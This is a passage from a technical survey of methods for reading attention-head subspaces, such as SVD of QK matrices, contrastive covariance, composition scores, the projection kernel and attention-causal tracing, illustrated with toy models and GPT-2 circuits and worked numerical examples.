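This is the same reading direction as before, 37 degrees from the direction in which the model writes position. A singular vector therefore estimates the direction in which the head reads a feature, which can differ from the direction in which the model stores it. Multiplying the singular vector by $\Sigma_f$, if it is known, recovers the stored direction.

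When the features are isotropic, $\Sigma_f$ and $\Sigma_g$ are multiples of the identity matrix, so whitening changes only a vector's length and the singular vectors point exactly along $f_1$ and $g_1$. Isotropic features need not be orthogonal. The five features arranged as a pentagon are isotropic, so a singular vector could match one of them exactly, but a head reading along that vector would still pick up interference from neighbouring features.

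The proof begins from the fact that the loss is lowest when the head's attention weights equal the target weights for every input. Two sets of softmax weights are equal only if their scores differ by a constant. The gap between any two keys' scores must therefore also match the target. With $W_T$ for the matrix that generates the target scores,

$$x^T (W_{QK} - W_T)(y_j - y_1) = 0$$

for every query token $x$ and every pair of key tokens. If the queries and the differences between keys vary in all directions, this is possible only when $W_{QK} = W_T$.

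The token vectors vary in all directions only if the features span the space and each feature is present in some tokens and absent from others. Franco and colleagues assume that features occur independently and with equal probability, and that queries are independent of keys. They also assume unlimited data, a single attended pair and a head that reaches the minimum, but their theorem does not show that gradient descent reaches it. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) proves such a result for a different task, in which a simplified attention model must find the one relevant token and predict a number from it.

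The most important assumption in the proof is that the target scores are generated by a matrix already built from the whitened features. The informal statement of the theorem uses a simpler target, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The proof shows that the head must copy the matrix, but the whitened form comes from the choice of target. That choice is reasonable because, with more features than dimensions, a matrix generally can't score 1 for one pair of features and exactly 0 for all the others, and the whitened matrix is the closest least-squares fit. Still, the theorem doesn't prove that a head trained on the simpler target would learn the whitened matrix. The toy experiments are better evidence on that point, because their targets depend directly on the features' strengths.

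### Uneven and rare features

A second theorem allows small departures from isotropy. The deviation is the largest amount by which $\Sigma_f$ stretches or shrinks any direction, after it is scaled so that isotropic features would give the identity matrix. If the deviation is 0.05 on both the query and key sides, the singular vectors are within 16 degrees of the features. Above about 0.11, the theorem gives no guarantee.

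Real models are far outside this range. Franco and colleagues measured the deviation in GPT-2, using an SAE's dictionary in place of the true features, and found values between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. They then froze the features in the toy model, stretched them along one random direction by similar amounts, and trained only the head. Even near the top of the range, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. They call this good alignment, but a random direction would score about 0.61 on the same measure, because each feature is matched to the closest of 10 singular vectors in only 10 dimensions. Multiplying the singular vectors by $\Sigma_f$, as the first theorem suggests, improved the match considerably.

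The features in these toy models also occur independently, unlike real features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes small networks trained to compress lists of the words present in real text. These networks assigned related directions to words that occur together, so that the overlap between directions helped reconstruct the lists. If language models do the same, their features will form clusters, and a singular vector could point along a direction that a cluster shares.

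In most of the toy experiments, features were also much more common than they are likely to be in a real model. Each was present 52% of the time by default, so a token contained about 10 of the 20. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, designed to resemble a language model's activations, about 34 of 16,384 features are active at once, or 0.2%. Alignment in the toy model held down to a frequency of 3.8% but failed at lower frequencies. Franco and colleagues explain that the attended pairs had become too rare for the head to learn them. Alignment also held when they changed the number of features, the head's dimension, the number of tokens, the random seed and the relative weight of the two losses.

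### Several pairs in one head

One head can attend to many pairs of features. In a larger experiment with 100 features in 50 dimensions, Franco and colleagues assigned the head 20 pairs (40 features), with target scores ranging from 26 down to 7. All 40 features aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values were in the same order as the target scores. The attended features again became orthogonal to the rest. If 40 features each take up one dimension, the other 60 must share the remaining 10, so a feature's importance to the head affects how the network stores the other features.

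The order of events during training helps explain this arrangement. In a smaller run with four pairs, the first singular vector settled by about step 1,500, while its feature had hardly moved. The second singular vector shifted until about step 4,000, and its feature then jumped to become orthogonal to the first feature. The singular vectors can rotate to follow the features, so making the features orthogonal improves reconstruction without making attention worse.

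The different target scores may matter more than they seem to. When two pairs have the same singular value, their singular vectors are not unique. For example, in the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{bmatrix}$$

the SVD can use $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, or equally well $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. If the head matches one feature along each axis with equal strength, the SVD still identifies the right two-dimensional subspace, but it may return mixtures of the two features. In the experiments described here, Franco and colleagues gave each pair a different target, which avoids the problem. In a real head, nearly equal singular values would make individual singular vectors unreliable.

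A head also has a limited number of dimensions. When a 5-dimensional head had to handle between 5 and 10 pairs, most singular vectors still matched one feature each. The pairs with the lowest targets all shared the weakest singular vector, so the head couldn't tell them apart and could match a feature from one pair with a feature from another. Real layers can divide features among several heads. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, proves in an idealised model that dividing a fixed number of key dimensions among more heads reduces this kind of interference, even if each token needs to attend to only one other. A single-head toy model can't show how trained heads divide features among themselves, but researchers have studied this in whole transformers trained on data from several independent processes.

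Rotary position encoding did not prevent alignment in a preliminary test with 16 positions. Franco and colleagues trained a head on four pairs of features, three with target scores that did not depend on position and one with a target that varied with distance. All four pairs aligned with the singular vectors of the QK matrix for distance zero. The head used its slower rotations to match the first three pairs, and the rotation whose speed fitted the target to match the fourth. This is consistent with Barbero and colleagues' suspicion that heads in Gemma 7B carry meaning in their slow rotations.

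### Contrastive covariance

The SVD of the weights returns unlabeled directions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead start with a named feature and look for the directions that encode it.

The method was tested on a retrieval task. A head receives 16 payload tokens, each containing two hidden codes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and one of 10 labels. A separate selector token contains the codes of one payload token, and the head has to output that token's label. The codes are lists of numbers, which are either 1 or −1 in one version of the task and continuous in the other. Fixed random matrices write the codes into the tokens, with one pair ($A_1$, $A_2$) for payload tokens and another ($B_1$, $B_2$) for the selector. Because the pairs differ, the head can't compare the tokens' vectors directly and has to learn query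 and key matrices that align the two representations of the same code.

To find the subspace for $z_1$, the researchers pair each query $q$ with two keys. The matched key $k^+$ has the same $z_1$ as the query, and the mismatched key $k^-$ has a different one, $z_1'$. Both keys have the same randomly chosen $z_2$. The method multiplies the query by each key to form a matrix, averages over many samples, and subtracts:

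$$\Delta C = E[q\,(k^+)^T] - E[q\,(k^-)^T] = E[q\,(k^+ - k^-)^T]$$

Lee and colleagues ignore the noise in the tokens and assume that keys carry no information about the label. The two keys then differ only in $z_1$, so $k^+ - k^- = W_K A_1 (z_1 - z_1')$. The query is $q = W_Q(B_1 z_1 + B_2 z_2)$, where $z_2$ is the query's own second code. Substituting both gives

$$\Delta C = W_Q B_1\, E[z_1 (z_1 - z_1')^T]\, A_1^T W_K^T + W_Q B_2\, E[z_2 (z_1 - z_1')^T]\, A_1^T W_K^T$$

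The second term is zero if the codes are independent and average to zero. The first term contains only the directions in which the query and the key carry $z_1$. Its SVD gives a set of directions in query space and a matching set in key space, and its rank is the number of dimensions the code occupies.

With a code of one bit, the calculation is short. Suppose the query carries the bit along the direction $b$ and the key along $a$. The product of the two bits is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so the averages are $b\,a^T$ and $-b\,a^T$, and their difference is $2\,b\,a^T$. With $b = (2, 0)$ and $a = (0.6, 0.8)$,

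$$\Delta C = 2 \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2.4 & 3.2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 1. Its only non-zero singular value is 4, and its singular vectors are $(1, 0)$ in query space and $(0.6, 0.8)$ in key space.

The sum of the diagonal entries, 2.4, is the amount by which a match raises the attention score compared with a mismatch. If the key carried the bit along $(0, 1)$ instead, the singular value would still be 4, but the diagonal would sum to zero because the query and key directions would be perpendicular. The method would then find a subspace that has no effect on attention. A large $\Delta C$ therefore shows only that the query and key both carry the feature, and researchers need another test to find out whether the head uses it.

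The result also depends on the independence assumption. Suppose the query has a second bit, carried along $b_2$, which agrees with the first bit 80% of the time. The average product of the two bits is then 0.6, and the result becomes $2\,(b + 0.6\,b_2)\,a^T$. The key direction is still correct because the second code is kept the same in both keys. The query has no such control, so its direction is now a mixture of $b$ and $b_2$. Correlated features can therefore give a wrong query direction while the rank stays at 1.

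### Recovering the planted codes

Lee and colleagues trained 8-dimensional heads on codes of 2 to 6 numbers, and 16-dimensional heads on codes of 4 to 12. The tokens had 32 dimensions. The heads chose the right label 99% of the time, except that the 8-dimensional heads were right about 85% of the time on continuous codes.

Each code's estimated rank was the smallest number of singular values whose squares make up at least 99% of the sum of all the squares. For example, singular values of 10, 5 and 1 have squares of 100, 25 and 1. The first two make up 99.2% of the total, so the estimated rank is 2. This rule excludes small values produced by noise, but it can also miss a real dimension about a tenth as strong as the others. In the toy task, it gave the correct rank for both codes as long as the two together needed fewer dimensions than the head had.

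The method recovered the shape of the codes as well. A code of three numbers, each 1 or −1, has eight possible values, which form the corners of a cube. In a 16-dimensional head trained on codes of three and five numbers, Lee and colleagues projected the queries and keys onto the subspace they had found for the shorter code. The points formed eight clusters at the corners of a cube, and queries and keys with the same code fell into the same cluster. For continuous codes, the projected points formed a round cloud, as expected.

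To check that the head used these subspaces, they swapped parts of the correct token's key with parts of the key from another token chosen at random. Across 51,200 test samples, swapping the parts in both codes' subspaces moved all the attention from the correct token to the other one. Swapping the parts in random subspaces of the same size moved much less attention. This comparison becomes less useful as the two codes fill the head, because a random subspace of the same size then contains almost the entire key.

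### Split and mixed features

The toy task also shows that the features the method defines can differ from those the head uses. Lee and colleagues calculated how strongly each number in the query's codes interacts with each number in the key's codes. With continuous codes and enough dimensions, each number interacted mainly with its counterpart. The head was using a code of three numbers as three separate one-dimensional features, which makes sense because the numbers were independent.

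The method still returned one three-dimensional subspace, because the researchers had defined a match as agreement on the whole code. If they had varied one number at a time, the same calculation would have given three one-dimensional subspaces. Both answers correctly describe where the information is, so the rank of $\Delta C$ depends partly on how the researchers define the feature.

The second problem arises when the codes need more dimensions than the head has. The head then stores them in superposition, so numbers from one code interact with numbers from the other, and the method no longer recovers the correct ranks. In the simplest case, a head with one dimension has to match two independent bits, and its query and key are each the sum of the two. Calculating $\Delta C$ for either bit gives that one dimension. Each result looks like a clean subspace of rank 1, but they are the same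 subspace, so exchanging it between two keys changes both bits.

Accuracy is a poor indicator of this. The 8-dimensional heads kept their 99% accuracy on binary codes even when the two codes contained up to 12 numbers in total. A head only has to give the correct token the highest of 16 scores, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this compression possible by suppressing the lower scores.

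### What each method needs to know beforehand

| | SVD of the QK matrix | Contrastive covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The head's weights | The head's queries and keys, a named feature, and examples that match and differ in it |
| Result | Unnamed pairs of directions, ordered by strength | A subspace for the named feature, with an estimate of its rank |
| Conditions in the toy models | Features spread fairly evenly, distinct strengths, enough dimensions in the head | Feature independent of everything else in the query, enough dimensions in the head |

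The SVD can reveal a feature nobody thought to look for, but someone then has to work out what each direction means. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes automating this step by applying tools made for labelling SAE features to singular vectors, and different singular vectors in the same head can receive different labels. The SVD also forces the directions on each side to be orthogonal, so it can't return two features that overlap, even when the head uses both.

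Contrastive covariance treats each feature separately, so the subspaces it returns can overlap or have several dimensions. But it can only find features that researchers have thought of and can vary in a controlled way. This is easy when they built the codes themselves and much harder with text, where changing a word's category usually changes other things too. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, they had to choose categories such as fruits and animals in advance. Franco and colleagues could not compare singular vectors with known features in GPT-2 and Pythia, so they tested the indirect prediction that, if the two align, a few singular vectors should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others.

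## Reading subspaces from the weights of trained heads

In a trained language model, the weights fix which directions each head can read and write, and researchers study these directions in two ways. They compare two heads' weights, without running the model, to find out whether the later head reads what the earlier one writes. This comparison covers everything a head could do on any text. Researchers also run the model on a particular prompt and project its activations onto directions taken from the weights, which shows what a head does on that prompt.

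### The composition score

An earlier head can influence a later one through its queries, keys or values. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token heads affect the inhibition heads' values, and the inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head affects the induction head's keys. Elhage and colleagues proposed measuring such connections with the composition score, which multiplies the two heads' matrices:

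$$CS(W_2, W_1) = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F}$$

$W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $W_2$ is the later head's OV matrix for a connection through values, its QK matrix for a connection through keys, and the transpose of its QK matrix for a connection through queries. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head maps to zero.

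The score worked in small models, but Merullo and colleagues found it too noisy to use in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that work together in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. One reason is that the score barely changes when two heads share a single direction. Suppose every non-zero singular value of both heads is 1, and the directions they read and write are random. The score is then typically about 0.036. If one of the 64 directions the earlier head writes falls entirely within the directions the later head reads, the score rises only to 0.039, because the other 63 directions still account for most of it.

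Merullo and colleagues therefore split one head's matrix into its 64 rank-1 SVD terms and scored each term separately. In the same example, an unconnected term still scores about 0.036, but the connected one scores 0.125.

### Inhibition and duplicate-token channels

Researchers number heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so head 8.6 is in layer 8. Merullo and colleagues add a third number for the SVD term, as in 8.6.2. They applied their method to the four inhibition heads of the IOI circuit (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) and one name mover, 9.9. In each inhibition head, one or two terms dominated the connection. Term 8.6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average term in its head. The duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two terms. On long sequences of random tokens, the directions of these two terms separated repeated tokens from new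 ones fairly well.

They call these low-dimensional paths communication channels, following Elhage and colleagues. To test whether the model uses them, they set one singular value of a head's weights to zero, which deletes one term and leaves the rest of the head intact. They measured the effect with an inhibition score, which is the name mover's attention weight on the correct name minus its weight on the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the best-connected term of a single head generally lowered this score by 7% to 14%, though the deletion had little effect for head 7.3.

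A second edit kept only one term per inhibition head. The average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when that was the best-connected term, and to 0.04 when it was the term with the largest singular value. The strongest directions in these heads are therefore almost useless for this task, and a researcher who inspected only those would have missed the channel.

The output of a rank-1 term lies on a line, so the term can send only one number. Merullo and colleagues replaced a whole head's output with chosen points on that line, using 100 sentences with the correct name first and 100 with it second. Moving 8.10.1 in one direction made the name mover attend less to the first name, and moving it the other way made it attend less to the second, whichever names the sentence contained. The replacement bypasses the inhibition head's attention, so the names could not have supplied this signal.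 The channel carries a position in the text, which agrees with the earlier finding that the inhibition heads' position signal has a larger effect than their name signal.

Adding or removing the two duplicate-token directions at one of the names also changed which name the model inhibited. Other terms and random heads did not have these effects. When Merullo and colleagues swapped the content of the inhibition channel between matched sentences, the average margin between the two names fell by 97.5%, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

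Pythia-160M, a model of similar size to GPT-2, also has such a channel. Its inhibition head 6.6 communicates with a name mover mainly through one term. On ordinary web text, GPT-2's inhibition heads are most active in lists, where they attend from a comma or an "and" to items that have already appeared.

### A three-dimensional index for list items

This behaviour in lists led Merullo and colleagues to design a task with more than two candidates. Each prompt names several objects to buy, then names all but one of them again in a different order, so the missing object is the correct next word. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small got worse as the lists grew and tended to choose the last object whether or not it was right.

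Changing one inhibition term could move the name mover's attention only to the first or last object. Merullo and colleagues then varied three terms together, one from each inhibition head except 7.3, over a grid of values from −100 to 100. At each point, they ran the prompts and recorded which object the name mover attended to most. The three-dimensional space divided into one region for the first object, one for the last, and wedge-shaped regions between them for the others. As the lists grew, the wedges narrowed, and at around 9 or 10 objects they began to break up.

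The researchers think this crowding helps explain the errors on long lists. To test this, they set the three terms to a point in the region for the correct object. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four objects.

This intervention shows that the name mover can follow the index more accurately than the model sets it, but it isn't a way to fix the model because it depends on knowing the answer in advance. The evidence that crowding limits performance is weaker. The regions break up at about the lengths where the intervention stops helping much, but nobody enlarged the space to see whether long lists became easier. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse with length, but more slowly, and Merullo and colleagues did not check whether these models use the same mechanism.

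### Finding connections nobody had described

In most of these experiments, earlier work had already identified the heads involved. Merullo and colleagues also tried to find new connections from the weights. They searched for terms that score highly with the QK matrix of name mover 9.9, and head 8.3 stood out. They then ran the model on web text and found that this head often attends to words that could plausibly come next.

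In a follow-up test with 84 verb-noun pairs, head 8.3 attended to "pork" much more strongly from "eating" than from "drinking". But adding head 8.3's output direction to the residual stream changed the name mover's attention only slightly and inconsistently. The connection had looked plausible from the weights, but only experiments on text suggested what the head does.

The method failed on the induction circuit, where no single term linked the previous-token head 4.11 to the induction head 5.5. This may be because the connection has to carry the identity of any token in the vocabulary, which takes many directions, so no one direction stands out.

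### The projection kernel

A measure that adds up the overlap in all directions may suit such connections better. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) proposed one in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. It ignores the singular values and compares the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to with the 64-dimensional subspace that another head reads its queries, keys or values from.

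The comparison uses principal angles. To find the first one, take the direction in each subspace that comes closest to the other subspace, and measure the angle between the two. For the next angle, repeat the search among directions perpendicular to those already used. The projection kernel of two $m$-dimensional subspaces is

$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

and ranges from 0, when the subspaces are orthogonal, to $m$, when they are identical.

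Suppose one plane in three-dimensional space contains the directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and another contains $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The dot products between the two pairs of directions form the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{bmatrix}$$

Its singular values, 1 and 0.6, are the cosines of the principal angles, so the angles are 0 and about 53 degrees. The projection kernel is $1 + 0.36 = 1.36$. The planes share one direction and partly overlap in a second.

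If all of a head's singular values were equal, the projection kernel and the composition score would rank connections in much the same way. When the values are unequal, the rankings differ because the composition score depends mostly on the strongest directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two measures across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. But among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which are the ones a researcher would look at, the correlation nearly disappeared or turned slightly negative.

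They tested both measures on the IOI task. They took the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified and added other previous-token and induction heads, for a total of 36 of the model's 144. They used each measure to rank 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and checked whether these 36 heads came near the top. The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.25.

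| Later head reads through | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Values | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 |

By this standard, the ordinary composition score is barely better than chance. The projection kernel is clearly better, though still far from reliable, and it also beat the composition score on average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. For values, a different similarity measure reached 0.428. However, the comparison didn't include the SVD version of the composition score, which Merullo and colleagues introduced because the ordinary one was noisy. A measure can also do well on this test by ranking pairs of circuit heads highly, even pairs that don't communicate.

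Scores for individual connections are more direct evidence. The projection kernel gave high scores to the connections from inhibition head 8.10 to several name movers and their backups, and to connections from previous-token heads, including 4.11, to induction heads. But it gave low scores to the known connection between duplicate-token heads and the keys of the inhibition heads.

### Head 4.7, an identity head

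In Yamagiwa and colleagues' diagram of the highest-scoring connections, head 4.7 (L4H7 in their notation) appeared as a hub. Many earlier heads write to the directions it reads its values from, and many later heads read from the directions it writes to. This pattern suggested that the head passes on information already present at a token. They checked and found that each token mostly attends to itself in this head, which makes it an identity head.

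They could not say what this head contributes, since the residual stream already carries information forward at each token. They also did not establish whether head 4.7 is special among identity heads, several of which are in the first layers.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tried to interpret the subspaces from the weights by finding the vocabulary items whose output vectors lie mostly within the subspace a head writes to. They found personal pronouns for head 9.4 and punctuation for 8.5. For head 10.6, a backup name mover, they found many political words. They then looked for matching effects in ordinary text but found no meaningful pattern. A list of nearby words can therefore suggest a function the head doesn't have.

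### Splitting one attention score into terms

Weights alone can't show which of a head's 64 directions matter for a particular sentence. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, addressed this by applying the SVD of the QK matrix to a single attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Here $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the paired query-side and key-side directions, and $\sigma_k$ is their singular value. A pair with a small singular value can still dominate an attention score if the query token's vector has a large enough component along $u_k$ and the key token's vector has a large enough component along $v_k$.

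Franco and Crovella set aside the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less and count the remaining terms as the signal. If the terms are 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, they set aside the last four, which sum to −1, because adding the 5 would make the sum positive. The signal is then 9 and 5.

They applied this rule in GPT-2 small whenever a head put more than half its attention on one token, excluding attention to the first token of the text. The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The number of terms suited the head's function. Previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one term and inhibition head 8.6 on about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, as expected for a head that has to compare whole identities. The numbers were similarly small on short excerpts from a general text collection.

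The rule makes scores look somewhat sparse whether or not the directions are meaningful. If 64 positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the rule sets most of them aside, even when the directions are random. A small number of remaining terms is therefore weak evidence by itself, and a fair test has to compare the singular vectors with other directions.

### Tracing terms back to earlier heads

The residual stream is a sum, so each large term can be divided among the components that wrote to the token. Franco and Crovella projected every earlier head's output onto the signal directions and kept the smallest group of heads that supplied at least 70% of the total. They then repeated the process for each of those heads.

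For two of the name movers, measuring contributions in all 64 directions implicated many heads and hid the known connections. Projecting onto only the signal directions made inhibition head 8.6 stand out for both. Over 256 IOI sentences, about half the heads in a filtered version of the traced circuit were also in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the filtered version included 69% of the heads in theirs. The trace also added heads missing from the earlier account, such as 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6.

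Franco and Crovella then subtracted individual signals from the residual stream. These changes were tiny, and the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after was generally above 0.999. Yet almost every removal reduced the margin between the names, and doubling a signal generally increased it. For comparison, they made the same changes along directions of the same head that were not part of the signal.

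### Attention-causal communication

A large score doesn't guarantee attention, because the softmax compares it with the scores of other tokens. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) therefore looked for the information that makes a head prefer one token to the rest. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the problem as finding the fewest earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace.

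They replaced the softmax with relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of all the other available tokens. If the scores are 10, 4, 3 and 2, the first token's relative attention is $10 - 3 = 7$. Relative attention is positive whenever a token receives more than an equal share of the attention. Because it is linear in the scores, they could divide it among singular directions and then among earlier components, as before.

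This method requires only one run of the model, without a second prompt for comparison or an additional network to train. Franco and Crovella also used it to find what they call control signals, which produce attention sinks. They found these signals on the attended token in GPT-2 and on the attending token in Gemma 2 2B. Some of the singular vectors involved are nearly identical across heads.

The linear substitute, relative attention, can change substantially when the actual attention weights barely do. Suppose two tokens have scores of 10 and 9 and a third has a score of −50. Raising the third score to −20 lowers the first token's relative attention from 30.5 to 15.5, but its attention weight stays at 73%. A trace based on relative attention can therefore include signals that have no effect on where the head attends.

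Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* with a method called ACC++. It treats each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate signal. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the actual attention weight, then removes them one at a time, recomputing the softmax, until the weight drops below a threshold.

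On the IOI task, the resulting circuits averaged 154 connections instead of 639 in GPT-2 small, and 215 instead of 7,086 in Gemma 2 2B. Most signals used only one singular direction. A signal missing from the circuit may still be relevant, because the search stops as soon as it has removed enough to break the head's attention. The method also doesn't trace what caused a signal written by a feed-forward layer, the part of the model that processes each token separately.

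Franco and colleagues next had a language model describe each signal from the text that activated it most. They then checked whether a judge model matched the description to such text more often than to random text. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The test only uses random text for comparison, so a description that passes may still be vague or incomplete.

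Name mover 9.9 received signals pointing in roughly opposite directions depending on whether the correct name came first or second, which fits well with the position channel described above. Merullo and colleagues had found the same kind of reversal by moving an inhibition head's output along a line. According to the automatic descriptions, the circuit for sentences with the correct name second marks that name as the second item in a parallel pair, while the model relies on more general cues about repeated structure when the correct name comes first.

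The same head can also use different signals for different languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for IOI sentences grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Circuits for related languages were more alike, but the four languages compared (English, Spanish, French and Portuguese) form only six pairs.

### A test against rotated directions

In the study that proved the alignment theorem for toy models, Franco and colleagues also supplied the comparison that sparse decomposition had lacked. They measured how far relative attention depends on a few terms with

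$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |t_k|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k t_k^2}$$

where $t_k$ are the $n$ terms. $S$ is 1 if all the terms are the same size and $1/n$ if only one of them is non-zero. Unlike the rule that sets terms aside, it doesn't let positive and negative terms cancel.

They followed Pythia-160M through training, using the heads and tokens that earlier work had linked to the IOI task. As training went on, attention came to depend on fewer terms, and by the end one to four singular vectors could typically account for a head's relative attention. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values the same, the drop in $S$ disappeared. The largest terms also often had some of the smallest singular values. So the sparsity must depend on the particular directions that training produced, and can't be the result of a few directions with large singular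 values. In GPT-2, most heads in the IOI circuit also needed few directions, though the number varied with the head's function.

This is good evidence that singular vectors are a better basis for these heads than random directions. It doesn't show that each singular vector is a feature, because a direction shared by a cluster of features, or a sink signal, would also produce a few large terms. Some heads in the circuit did not become very sparse, and Franco and colleagues did not test heads outside the circuit.

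In related work on image models, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) studied how image patches attend to each other and proposed reading each pair of singular vectors as a pair of interacting features (*Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*).

### Several functions within one head

If different directions carry different information, a single head may perform several functions at once. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) searched for such functions by learning a number between 0 and 1 for every singular direction in GPT-2 small, including those of the feed-forward layers. Training aimed to preserve the model's original predictions while pushing as many of these numbers as possible towards zero.

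On the IOI task, about 9% of the directions were enough to keep the model's predictions fairly close to the original, though accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On a number-comparison task, fewer than 5% of the directions remained, but the exact-match score was only 0.33, compared with 0.77 for IOI. The task and the measure therefore affect how much of the computation a small set of directions preserves.

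Ahmad and colleagues then examined the name mover 9.6 and described three of its directions:

- The first responds to the start of the text, with values 20 to 25 times larger for the first token than for later ones.
- The seventh separates names from actions, averaging 3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave".
- The 28th is high for names and low for words such as "the", and often higher for a name's first mention than for its second. In one sentence, "Kevin" scored 5.22 and then 2.07.

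The first direction may have more to do with the attention sink than with names, since similar directions appear in other heads whatever the task. The other two overlap because both respond to names. The researchers based these descriptions on how tokens project onto the directions, and they acknowledge that this doesn't establish what each direction causes. The results support the idea that a head reads several kinds of information, but they don't show that it performs three independent computations.

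### Orthogonal directions and missing inputs

The requirement that singular vectors be orthogonal can give misleading results even when a head reads its features perfectly. Suppose a head matches query feature $(1, 0)$ with key feature $(1, 0)$, and query feature $(0.6, 0.8)$ with key feature $(0, 1)$, at equal strength. Its QK matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}$$

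The two query features are 53 degrees apart, so they can't both be singular vectors. The first query-side singular vector lies halfway between them, and the second points along their difference. The key-side singular vectors are mixtures too, each 45 degrees from both key features, although the key features are orthogonal.

When a query contains only the first feature and a key contains only its partner, the score of 1 splits into terms of 0.8 and 0.2. A reader of those terms would wrongly conclude that two features were present. As with equal singular values, the subspace is more reliable than the individual directions in it. Ahmad and colleagues list fixed singular vectors as a limitation of their method. Other methods split weights into rank-1 parts without requiring them to be orthogonal.

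Comparing weights also does not show which inputs occur. A head may have a large singular value along a direction that the residual stream rarely contains, or two heads may share a direction that neither uses on real text. Later layers can also erase what an earlier head wrote. Projecting a prompt's activations onto the singular vectors shows which directions are in use, but only for the prompts tested.

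### How rotary encoding changes the QK matrix

Most of the weight analysis described here comes from GPT-2, where each head has a single QK matrix rather than one for each distance. To see how much the distance can matter with rotary encoding, suppose a two-dimensional head has

$$W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

At distance zero, the SVD pairs the first query direction with the first key direction, with strength 3. At a distance where the rotation reaches 90 degrees, it pairs the first query direction with the second key direction. What the head appears to match therefore depends on the distance at which a researcher computes the SVD.

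Merullo and colleagues named rotary position embeddings as an obstacle to calculating composition scores for queries and keys. The projection kernel avoids this problem because the rotation happens after the head has read from the residual stream. The rotation changes how directions are paired and how strongly, but not the 64-dimensional subspaces that the head reads from. In many rotary models, several heads also share the same keys and values. This sharing produced so many tied scores in Qwen2-0.5B that Yamagiwa and colleagues left the model out of their search for hubs.

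For tracing individual scores, the 2025 version of attention-causal communication used a separate matrix for each distance. ACC++ restores a single matrix by moving the rotation into the token vectors. Let $W_Q^{+}$ and $W_K^{+}$ be pseudoinverses, chosen so that $W_Q W_Q^{+}$ and $W_K W_K^{+}$ equal the identity matrix. Define

$$\tilde{x}_i = W_Q^{+} R^i W_Q\, x_i, \qquad \tilde{x}_j = W_K^{+} R^j W_K\, x_j$$

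Multiplying $\tilde{x}_i$ by $W_Q$ gives the rotated query $R^i W_Q x_i$, and the same holds for the key. The score is therefore

$$s_{ij} = \tilde{x}_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, \tilde{x}_j$$

with the same QK matrix at every distance and only one SVD per head. This requires query and key matrices of full rank that don't magnify rounding errors too much, and Franco and colleagues confirmed that the models they traced meet this condition.

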